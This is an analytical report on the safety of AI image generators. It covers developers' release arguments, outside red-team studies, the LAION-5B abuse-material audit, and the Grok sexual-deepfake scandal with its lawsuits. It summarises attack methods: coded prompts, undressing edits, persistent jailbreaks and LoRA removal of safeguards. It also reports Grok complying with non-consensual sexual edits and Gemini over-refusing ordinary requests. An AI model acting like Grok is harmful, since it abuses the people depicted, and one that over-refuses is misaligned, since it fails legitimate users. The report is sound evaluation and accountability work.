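Google's cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image don't mention launch thresholds. The 3.1 Flash Image card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for more on content safety, and that card does contain launch thresholds. But Gemini 3 Flash produces only text, and the automated safety tests in its card cover written answers to text and to uploaded pictures, not pictures that a model generates. Google says the thresholds reflect its child-safety commitments across its models and products, so its image models may well have had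 to meet similar ones, though the image cards don't confirm this.

Google also uses text models to draw conclusions about severe risks from image models. It calls its thresholds for these risks Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation measures. Google sets them by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. The levels cover areas including weapons information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation.

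For Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google DeepMind reported only that Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying text model, had reached none of the levels. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, it reasoned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model at the time, which had reached none of the levels. The company expected the image model to perform similarly, so it was confident that the image model was unlikely to reach any. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) gives the same reasoning, except that it describes the image model as less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

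Calling the image model "less capable" than the text model, rather than "similar" to it, makes the argument much stronger. Let T be the threshold for some dangerous task, P the text model's ability at the task and I the image model's ability. If P < T and I ≤ P, then I < T. "Less capable" implies I ≤ P, but if the models are only "similar", I could be slightly higher than P. In that case, the conclusion depends on how far below the threshold the text model was, and Google doesn't give that margin in the image card.

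Even the stronger version of the argument only works for tasks that both models can do. It is convincing for cyberattacks and AI research, where the danger comes mainly from code and planning. Giving a weaker model the ability to draw is unlikely to make it better at hacking than a stronger text model. The argument is weak when the danger comes from the picture itself. P doesn't exist for persuasion with fake photographs, for example, because a text model can't make any to measure. This matters for harmful manipulation, one of the areas in Google's own framework.

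Biology falls in between. Google could argue that an image model needs knowledge of a dangerous procedure to draw it correctly, and that tests of the text model already cover that knowledge. But a labelled diagram may help a novice follow steps that would be confusing in writing. OpenAI had experts review its model's pictures but published no comparison with written answers, so the review doesn't show how much difference a diagram makes. It does show that a developer can test the pictures directly, and that such tests can lead it to change its safeguards.

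Google says of its text model that it "deemed Gemini 3 Flash was acceptable for deployment", in line with the risk acceptance criteria of its safety framework. The three image cards contain no equivalent statement. They mention ethics and safety reviews before release but not what the reviewers concluded. Neither Google's severe-risk areas nor OpenAI's tracked categories include sexual images of real people, so an image model could stay below every one of these thresholds and still generate a fake nude of a classmate on request.

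### FLUX.2 and releases that can't be undone

Black Forest Labs, by contrast, based its release decision on this kind of abuse. The company sells access to hosted models and also publishes open weights. Its FLUX.2 family, announced in *FLUX.2* (2025), includes FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that can generate and edit pictures.

*FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs' model card, gives the most complete account of a release decision among the image generators discussed here. The company first removed several kinds of sexual material from the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to filter out known CSAM. After the main training, it trained the model further to suppress the abilities needed to produce CSAM and NCII. Outside testers attacked unfinished versions using text alone, one uploaded picture or several, and the company used their findings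 for another round of safety training.

Before release, outside testers ran a final check on the version that Black Forest Labs planned to publish, using about 2,800 attack prompts in total and comparing it with other open models. The company concluded that its model was highly resistant to these attacks and more resistant than the leading alternatives. It then approved the open release of FLUX.2 [dev], under a non-commercial licence, and a hosted version called FLUX.2 [pro]. Testing the final version matters because safety training can leave gaps or create new ones, and earlier tests cannot show how the model people download will behave.

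Black Forest Labs published figures in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026). By then it had released five open FLUX.2 models, including four smaller ones called [klein]. It had hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test each model before release. Some of Cinder's prompts asked for forbidden images directly, while others used coded language or harmless-sounding substitutes. The testers also uploaded pictures and tried to get the models to undress people, make them look younger, or combine several pictures into an abusive scene. Human labellers then judged the results. For non-consensual intimate imagery, they considered whether the person was in a state of undress and still identifiable.

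Black Forest Labs reported that safety training had reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98% compared with earlier versions. It also said its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The tests used about 3,800 prompts.

Both results are relative, and the company didn't publish the failure rates behind them. Suppose an early version had produced forbidden images for 500 of 1,000 prompts. A 77% reduction would leave 115 failures and a 98% reduction would leave 10. If the early version had failed only 50 times, the same reductions would leave about 12 failures and 1 failure, respectively. The comparison with competitors has the same problem. If a rival failed on half the prompts, FLUX.2 could fail on almost 5% and still be more than ten times better.

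The company's chart shows each model's failure rate as a proportion of the rate for Hunyuan Image 3.0, the most vulnerable model in the test, which makes every other model look good. Models that could only generate from text, or only edit, faced only the attacks that applied to them, so the prompts weren't identical for all models. The post also gives no separate figures for CSAM and NCII, although a failure rate that some people might tolerate for one could be unacceptable for the other.

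Cinder's involvement makes the results more credible than those of an internal test, but Black Forest Labs paid for the work, chose its scope and wrote the public summary. The post includes neither the raw counts nor a report by Cinder. Black Forest Labs also doesn't describe the legal arrangements for testing whether the models could produce CSAM. That information would be useful to other developers, since OpenAI considers such testing illegal in the United States.

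The company defends open release partly as a way to let researchers and small businesses build on powerful models without depending on a few large firms. It also argues that openness invites scrutiny and lowers costs. Another of its arguments concerns "marginal risk", the danger that a release adds to what is already available. People who want to make abusive images can already download models with weaker protections. If FLUX.2 is much harder to misuse than those models, its release may add little danger, and may even help if legitimate developers switch to it.

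This argument is stronger for people who use the model as released than for those willing to modify it. Black Forest Labs promoted FLUX.2 [dev] as the most powerful open-weight model for generating and editing images, so anyone who removes its protections gets a better tool than they had before. Comparing each release with the worst model already available also sets a low bar.

Much therefore depends on how hard the protections are to remove, which Cinder's evaluation couldn't directly measure. People can retrain the whole model or train a small add-on file, known as a LoRA, that changes what the model draws. Black Forest Labs expects its safety training to increase the skill, data and computing power this takes. That is plausible, but it is a prediction, and once one person succeeds, others can use the resulting file. The company also relies on sites where people share models, such as Hugging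 Face and CivitAI, to remove abusive add-ons, but those sites can't remove copies that circulate elsewhere.

Black Forest Labs says that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities. It can make sure that filters run on its own servers. The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires users to apply filters or manual review, and the company may contact known users at random to check. The company is unlikely to know about someone who runs the model on a home computer to make pictures of a neighbour. Two of the smaller models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters. The company found the fewest vulnerabilities in its [klein] models, which is reassuring because it expects them to be the most widely used on people's own machines.

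Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't fully withdraw a model if someone discovers a vulnerability after release. It also has limited control over who downloads the files. On its own page, people must share their contact information and accept the licence before they can get FLUX.2 [dev], but Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev* republishes the same files under the same licence so that people can download them without that step.

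## Tests by outsiders without the developer's help

Academics, journalists and campaigners usually test image generators as ordinary customers, unlike Cinder, which Black Forest Labs paid. They choose their own prompts and judges, and can publish results the developer dislikes. But they see only a product's inputs and outputs, so when no image appears they often can't tell whether the system refused, a filter blocked the request or the image, or something broke.

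### Hateful images with animal characters

Racist propaganda has long used animals to stand for groups of people, as when the Nazis drew Jews as rats. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators would make such pictures. The researchers collected 65 hateful scenes from the message board 4chan and from Wikimedia Commons, then asked the generators for versions with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu dolls. Of 14,250 planned requests to models from six companies, 88.3% ended in a picture that human annotators labelled hateful.

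GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, had the lowest rates. It produced a hateful picture for 66.6% of text requests, 68.0% of edits and 75.3% of requests in two-step conversations. In its September 2026 comparison, OpenAI reported a 0.36% rate for hate with Images 2.0.

Part of the gap comes from the prompts. Chu and colleagues kept a scene only if both reviewers found it clearly hateful, and 35 of 792 pictures from 4chan passed. Almost any faithful drawing of such a scene would count as a failure. OpenAI used a broader set of prompts, and its grader rated the resulting picture safe for 82.7% of the prompts about hate.

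The judges also differed. The human annotators had seen the original scenes with people in them, so they knew which stereotype to look for, while OpenAI used an automated grader, which may overlook hate when the characters are animals. Chu and colleagues found this weakness in OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5, which classified all 30 original Wikimedia images as hateful but only 73.9% of the animal versions. If OpenAI's filters and grader share the weakness, the filters will let such pictures through and the grader will count them as safe.

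The two tests also used different rules and may have covered different safeguards. Chu and colleagues took their definition of hate from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and used the API, where the chat model's refusals may not apply. The success rate of GPT Image 2 differed by more than 20 percentage points between English and Chinese prompts, and OpenAI doesn't state which languages it tested.

The 14,250 requests are weaker evidence than they seem because they repeat the same 65 scenes with different characters, languages and models. If the 35 scenes behind the text requests were a random sample of such scenes, the margin of error around 66.6% would be about 16 points either way, which is still far too small to explain the gap with OpenAI's figure. Disagreement among the annotators doesn't explain the gap either, because more than 93% of the generated pictures would still count as hateful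 even if every disputed picture were harmless.

An automated judge can work well for one kind of abuse and fail for another. *AnimalFarm* tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for hate only in text, on the 30 original images, and the tool flagged none of them. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used the same tool as its main judge because the tool agreed best with human labels in that study. The study tested models with all external safeguards switched off, so its scores don't apply to finished products.

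Some hateful pictures are also hard to label with a yes or no. In *Re-generating hate*, Crichton and Torres (2026) used commercial image models to re-create extremist images from Telegram and X. The models often removed the most explicit hateful symbols but kept the underlying prejudice. Such a picture might pass a filter and still work as propaganda.

### False claims and fake documents

Other tests cover pictures that look harmless but that people can use to cause harm, such as forged records or posters with unsafe medical advice. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 669 requests for such pictures to 11 commercial image generators. On average, the generators refused 2.45% of them. GPT Image 2 refused the most, 5.38%, but 94.6% of the pictures it made scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they carried out the harmful request.

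Three AI models gave these scores. Zhu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 300 pictures and found close agreement, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. That supports using the scores to compare pictures, but the human raters judged how useful the pictures looked, not whether anyone could commit fraud with them.

Ranking the models by refusal rate alone would be misleading. Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image refused the smallest share of requests, 0.45%, but its pictures also received the lowest harm scores, partly because it followed instructions less well. Across the 11 models, those that followed prompts better tended to receive higher harm scores. Part of this correlation came from the test's design, since the same AI judges rated both prompt-following and harm in the same pictures.

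In *FVH-Bench*, five people also compared 100 pictures with written versions of the same content and rated the pictures as more useful for the harmful purpose, especially for fabricated evidence and fake app screens. At least where the danger is deception, this weakens the case for judging an image model by tests of a text model, as Google does for severe risks.

In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on misinformation. They wrote 1,000 false claims and requested images of each in ten formats, such as a newspaper page or a television broadcast. When asked directly, Google's Nano Banana 2 produced pictures of the claim that were convincing, by an AI model's judgment, in 55.8% of cases, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash in 73.2%, GPT Image 2 in 77.0% and xAI's Grok image model in 89.4%.

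When asked directly whether the claims were true, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 identified all of them as false. Ye and colleagues see this as a failure to apply knowledge the models already have. But knowing that a claim is false doesn't settle whether to draw it, because a blanket refusal would also stop a film-maker who needs a fake front page or a teacher who wants an example of a hoax.

The table compares these results for GPT Image 2 with the closest categories in OpenAI's own September test.

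| Outside test | Judges | Outside result | OpenAI's closest category and failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, 1,050 text requests | People | 66.6% of requests led to a hateful picture | Hate, 0.36% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 669 requests | Three AI models | 94.6% of assessed pictures scored above 4 out of 5 for harm | Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing, 2.45% |
| Ye and colleagues, 10,000 requests | An AI model | 77.0% of requests led to a convincing picture of a false claim | Political, 1.06% |

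Much of the gap between the last two rows probably comes from different definitions of failure. Ye and colleagues count a convincing newspaper page about a false scientific discovery as a failure, while OpenAI may allow it. The 77.0% is how often the system does something these researchers think it should refuse, and the 1.06% is how often it breaks OpenAI's rules on OpenAI's prompts, so neither is the true rate of harmful pictures.

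Journalists have run smaller tests with claims already spreading online. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes a test by NewsGuard, which rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims. Its analysts gave Google's Nano Banana Pro (also called Gemini 3 Pro Image) 30 false claims about health, politics, the Middle East and well-known brands. The model made a convincing picture for every claim on the first attempt. In three cases it added details that made the hoax more believable, such as a real news presenter the prompt hadn't mentioned.

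If the model refused one such claim in ten, it would accept 30 in a row only about 4% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that it rarely refused claims like these in late 2025. But NewsGuard chose claims that suited pictures, so the result may not apply to other kinds of misinformation.

Google published no failure rate for this model, so the 30 out of 30 can't be compared with a figure from Google. Some of the pictures seem to conflict with Google's content rules. A fake CNN report that vaccines cause autism comes close to the medical advice on Google's list of forbidden content. A fake photograph of a flight attendant removing a passenger for wearing a MAGA hat doesn't clearly fit any category on that list, although Google's separate rules for users forbid misleading people. Google asked to see the pictures but didn't comment on them.

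Earlier tests found similar problems. The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 prompts about the 2024 US election on four tools for its report *Fake Image Factories*, and 41% of the 160 tests produced election disinformation. In another 2024 test, NewsGuard found that Grok made pictures supporting false stories in 16 of 20 cases. The rise from these figures to 30 out of 30 doesn't show that image generators became less safe, because the prompts and products were different.

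An outsider can also test whether a company keeps a specific promise. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including election candidates. Kayser-Bril reported in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that when AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, tested two of the largest providers before that year's European elections, they weren't following safeguards they had announced. Such a test avoids arguments about what should count as harmful, because the company has already chosen the rule.

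### Edits of uploaded photographs

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues tested how AI image editors respond to harmful instructions and harmful pictures. They paired each of 660 pictures, half of them harmful, with nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 requests. Some instructions were openly harmful, some were for ordinary changes such as better brightness, and some were to hide sensitive details.

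Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of harmful instructions, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 81.6%. When the picture was harmful but the instruction was ordinary, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. Both systems relied much more on the words than on the picture, although they detected sexual images better than most other harmful content.

The second pair of figures doesn't necessarily show a failure. Brightening a photograph of a war crime may help an investigator, but sharpening a sexual picture of someone who didn't consent could make the abuse worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right response is debatable. They also recorded only whether the system returned an edited picture, not whether the picture was harmful, so their results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rate of forbidden images.

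The study also covers over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, which OpenAI left out of its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. GPT Image 1 Mini blocked about 7% of harmless edits to harmless pictures with sensitive themes, compared with 0.7% of harmless edits to everyday photographs. A single overall rate would understate how often the system blocks harmless edits by people who work with sensitive subjects.

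Yang and colleagues tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor. The open-weight version, which they ran on their own computers, carried out every request, including the harmful ones. The version hosted by Alibaba blocked 7.2% of the harmful instructions, so the company's service added little protection in this test.

None of these requests tested whether a system respects the wishes of the person in the picture, but Reuters reporters tested this after X announced restrictions on Grok in January 2026. According to *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexual or humiliating versions, inventing stories in which the person pictured hadn't agreed.

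The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January. In 31 of those cases, a reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 a reporter had said that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. The reporters themselves judged the pictures. They didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't show how Grok would have handled those requests.

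The people in the photographs had agreed to take part in the test, but the testers told Grok in the prompts that they hadn't. Grok therefore had no basis for treating the requests as someone trying on swimwear virtually.

In a second round in late January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82%. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed the system. With so few prompts, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if the system hadn't changed.

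ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical prompts that the reporters tried. These refusals are useful evidence about OpenAI's and Google's products, because neither company publishes a separate failure rate for sexual images of real people. But The Independent doesn't report how many prompts the reporters sent to each rival. The prompts also openly described abuse, and someone who wanted an abusive picture would probably not mention the lack of consent.

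### A test with 21 images

*Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, a 2025 preprint, reports a test too small to establish much about how often the model produces unsafe images. Its researchers made 24 attempts across eight cases and obtained 21 images. Two human reviewers judged 19 of them (90%) unsafe.

Twelve of the 19 images behind that figure were suggestive but not explicit. Counting only the seven explicit ones lowers the rate to 33% of the images, or 29% of the attempts. The usual margin of error for 19 out of 21, about 70% to 99%, is too narrow because several attempts belonged to the same case and one success may have made the next more likely.

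Nano Banana blocked every direct request for explicit images and failed only when testers persistently tried to get past its safeguards. The preprint is good evidence that a determined user could obtain explicit images from the version tested. It can't show how many users would succeed, or whether the model was less safe than a competitor.

### The LAION-5B audit

Outsiders have also examined the pictures that image generators learn from. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to online images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

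In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected led to CSAM. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

Thiel couldn't lawfully download and look through the images. He first used the safety scores LAION had published for each entry to pick out links likely to lead to sexual material. He then had PhotoDNA, a hash-matching service, compare the linked images with known abuse images. He also looked for entries similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped check the results.

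The suspected entries were fewer than one in a million, so a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. Thiel's count was probably too low, because many links no longer worked and hash matching misses uncatalogued images.

Thiel could do this without a company's permission because LAION had published the links and scores. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't publish equivalent lists for their image generators. They may have filtered their data better than LAION did, but outsiders can't check. The lack of a similar discovery about their data is therefore not evidence that it was clean.

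LAION took the dataset offline after the report. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups. That month, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model trained on LAION data, from its page on Hugging Face. Neither step affected copies of the dataset or model that people had already downloaded. Outsiders could audit the dataset because it was public, but this also meant that anyone who downloaded it received links to abuse images.

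### What limits outside testing

Tests of hosted products can be fairly cheap. Yang and colleagues spent about $65 on nearly 6,000 requests to OpenAI's model. Legal risk and lack of access are often larger obstacles than cost.

None of the tests of image generators described above tried to produce CSAM. An outsider who succeeded could be committing a crime, as could a developer's red teamer, but the outsider would usually have less legal support. Studying tools made for abuse is also becoming riskier. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) discusses a measure that the UK government introduced in February 2025 against AI tools designed to generate CSAM. Criminalizing possession of these tools helps police act against abusers, but researchers who study them need a clear exemption.

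A company's terms of service can also discourage lawful tests. Google forbids using its AI to spread misleading claims "in order to deceive". NewsGuard's analysts weren't trying to deceive anyone, but Google decides how to apply its own rules. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he published pictures suggesting that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films, and banned him again when he opened another account. A researcher who expects to lose access may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass a company.

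Companies can also change a hosted product without telling its testers. Yang and colleagues used fixed model versions where they could, but a company may update the filters around a model without changing the model's name. Published tests lag behind new releases. Chu and colleagues published their results for GPT Image 2 in November 2026, the same month OpenAI launched Images 2.6. By then OpenAI had published system cards for two newer generations.

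Zhu and colleagues plan to publish their code and scoring rules but give sensitive prompts and pictures only to approved researchers. This restriction makes misuse harder, but it also means most readers cannot check whether the prompts were fair.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue outside testers or suspend their accounts if the testers do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. Reviewers are needed because an abuser could also claim to be doing research. Companies can't exempt anyone from criminal law, so tests involving CSAM would still need permission from the state, as in the UK plan for authorised testers.

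Better access could also help explain why outside results differ from developers' scores. OpenAI could let independent researchers run its hate prompts and have people judge the pictures. It could also use its grader to judge the pictures from *AnimalFarm*. Together, these tests would show how much of the difference between 0.36% and 66.6% comes from the prompts and how much from the judges.

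## What happened once the systems were in use

Court filings, press investigations and companies' abuse reports describe what the public did with image generators, which tests can't show because developers and outside testers choose their own prompts. These sources include only the abuse that somebody noticed. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot that xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence) built into the social network X.

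### What xAI had published about Grok

xAI had published very little that would have let an outsider judge the safety of Grok's images. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported in July 2025 that the company had launched Grok 4 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. A card for Grok 4, a language model, might not have covered image editing anyway.

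By the following month, xAI was offering Grok Imagine, an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode. Users could use it to turn AI-generated pictures into sexualised video clips, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). On 15 August 2025, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked authorities to investigate. They quoted an xAI employee as saying that the tool could "do nudity". Grok Imagine was then part of a standalone app that had some barriers to using real photographs, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

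xAI did publish rules for users, which prohibited the sexual exploitation of children, and X advertised a "zero tolerance" policy. It also published system prompts, the standing instructions that guide the model. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes how Virginia later quoted these instructions in a lawsuit. According to the state, they told Grok to "assume good intent" and added that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. The instructions were better evidence than the rules of how Grok would respond to a doubtful request, because they were addressed to the model and the rules were addressed to its users.

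X also had to assess its own risks under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). None of the three annual reports it has produced mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one report, X rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system.

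### The edits of December 2025 and January 2026

In December 2025, Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users of X, according to Virginia's complaint. A user could now tag @grok in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and the edited picture could appear on X without the original poster's consent.

Making the image editor available on X made abuse much easier, even if the model stayed the same. In the standalone app, an abuser had to find a photograph, upload it and find somewhere to share the result. On X, the photograph, the editor and the audience were in one place. A developer that documents safety only when it launches a new model can miss a change like this.

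Within weeks, users were asking Grok to undress people or put them in sexual poses. Most of the people pictured were women, and some appeared to be children. Three groups tried to measure the scale. Silverman reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the North Carolina Department of Justice quotes one by *The New York Times*. Computer Weekly describes a study by AI Forensics, a research organisation.

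| Study | Material | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million Grok images | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children |
| *The New York Times* | 4.4 million Grok images | Nine days | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

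CCDH's total means that about 13,000 of the 20,000 sampled pictures were sexualised. For a random sample of that size, the sampling error is only about one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for that total, and judging age from altered pictures adds further error that can't be calculated from the sample size.

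Some later accounts make the figure sound firmer than it is. Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, and it counts sexualised pictures of people who looked like children, not all of which would necessarily be CSAM in law. Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes* reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. His statement doesn't directly contradict CCDH, since a picture can sexualise a child without nudity.

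CCDH's total of 3 million for adults may include pictures of invented people, or of users who had edited their own photographs, so it isn't a count of victims. It also leaves out whatever people made privately in the Grok app, because CCDH counted only pictures posted on X. *The New York Times* found a lower share, but it counted only women and gave a minimum, which still comes to about 1.8 million pictures in nine days. The exact number matters little for judging xAI's safeguards, because no plausible error would make any of these estimates small.

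### xAI's restrictions

In January, xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images through Grok on X. Virginia argues that this didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". The paywall probably reduced the number of requests, and it makes users easier to identify, but it doesn't change which images the system will make.

On 14 January, X announced it had taken technical measures to stop the @grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that the tool would stop "undressing" real people where this is illegal, which implies a weaker rule elsewhere. According to Virginia, people could still make such pictures in the separate app and on the website.

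Musk explained the intended rule in a post that same day (reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Popular AI, 2026). With adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow nudity above the waist for imaginary adults but not for real ones, with variations between countries. To apply this rule, the system has to recognise whether a person is real and whether they are an adult. Companies that block all nudity don't need to make either judgement, but they also refuse some harmless pictures.

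The attorneys general who wrote to xAI that month said the new measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. But Reuters reporters still got such images from most of their prompts in late January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Old images that stay online are evidence of slow removal, but they don't prove that Grok was still making new ones. Oregon's justice department reports that nearly 30% of the images of children that CCDH found were also still public a week or more later.

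xAI itself has since acknowledged at least one serious failure. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. The suit puts the blame on the user, but it also means that the company accepts that Grok produced the pictures.

xAI gave its fullest public description of its safeguards in November 2026, after two states had sued it. It said that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every result afterwards, which is the same basic arrangement OpenAI describes in its system cards. Neither this statement nor the January announcement gave a failure rate, a test set or the date the checks began. Popular AI reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued.

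### Investigations and lawsuits

Nearly a year later, the main British and European investigations haven't produced a decision. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. Three days later, it welcomed X's new measures but continued the investigation (Ofcom, 2026). The UK Information Commissioner's Office also began an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

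Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the state of the case on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some X users could see pornography without proving they were adults, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The flaw wasn't directly related to Grok. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children seeing harmful material and focused on X's duties to assess and prevent illegal content. It has made no finding on those duties, but if it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

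The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Among other things, it is examining whether X assessed the risks and sent the Commission a report before adding Grok, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. A missing report would be a breach even if the safeguards had worked, so this question bears directly on disclosure. Brussels Signal reports in *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) that the Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026.

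That case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to overturn the fine. Vergnolle also links to a report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. Malaysia and Indonesia acted much faster than any of these authorities and announced temporary bans in January.

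In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits on 23 November under similar state laws. Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards, so the cases depend partly on what the companies told the public. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. No court has decided either case.

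Oregon also argues that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was unlawful in itself. It alleges that the companies lacked sufficient pre-release testing, prompt and image filters, and independent evaluation. SpaceX replies that users deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its protections. That may be true of some users, but it fits poorly with the Reuters test, in which reporters openly described the lack of consent and Grok still complied with most requests.

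Private plaintiffs have sued as well. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) describes a case that three women began and two more plaintiffs joined in July. One of the new plaintiffs, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from one photograph of her at age 11. If that is true, the images of her alone are as numerous as those in some official totals for a whole year. The plaintiffs also sued Stability AI for releasing an early Stable Diffusion model that they say lacked adequate safeguards.

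A federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women against xAI over sexual deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The plaintiff in another proposed class action alleges that xAI reused Grok's abusive output as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. xAI also failed in court to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reported.

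These cases may reveal why xAI's safeguards failed. The pictures prove that the safeguards failed as a whole, but the public record can't show whether xAI had no filter for such requests, had set one too loosely, or had one that failed under heavy use. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which makes a lack of investment plausible but doesn't identify the fault. Internal test results and filter settings from before December 2025 would be much stronger evidence, and they should still exist because of the Commission's order.

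### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot failed in a very different way. It drew racially diverse groups in historical settings where this was inaccurate, including Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. It also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Users got these results without attacking the system. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature.

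The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for a football player, for example, wouldn't always produce the same kind of person. It hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

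Raghavan's explanation is more useful than most of what xAI has published because it names two causes and links each to a visible error. He also gave it quickly and voluntarily. But he gave no figures for how common the errors were and didn't say whether Google had tested historical prompts before the launch.

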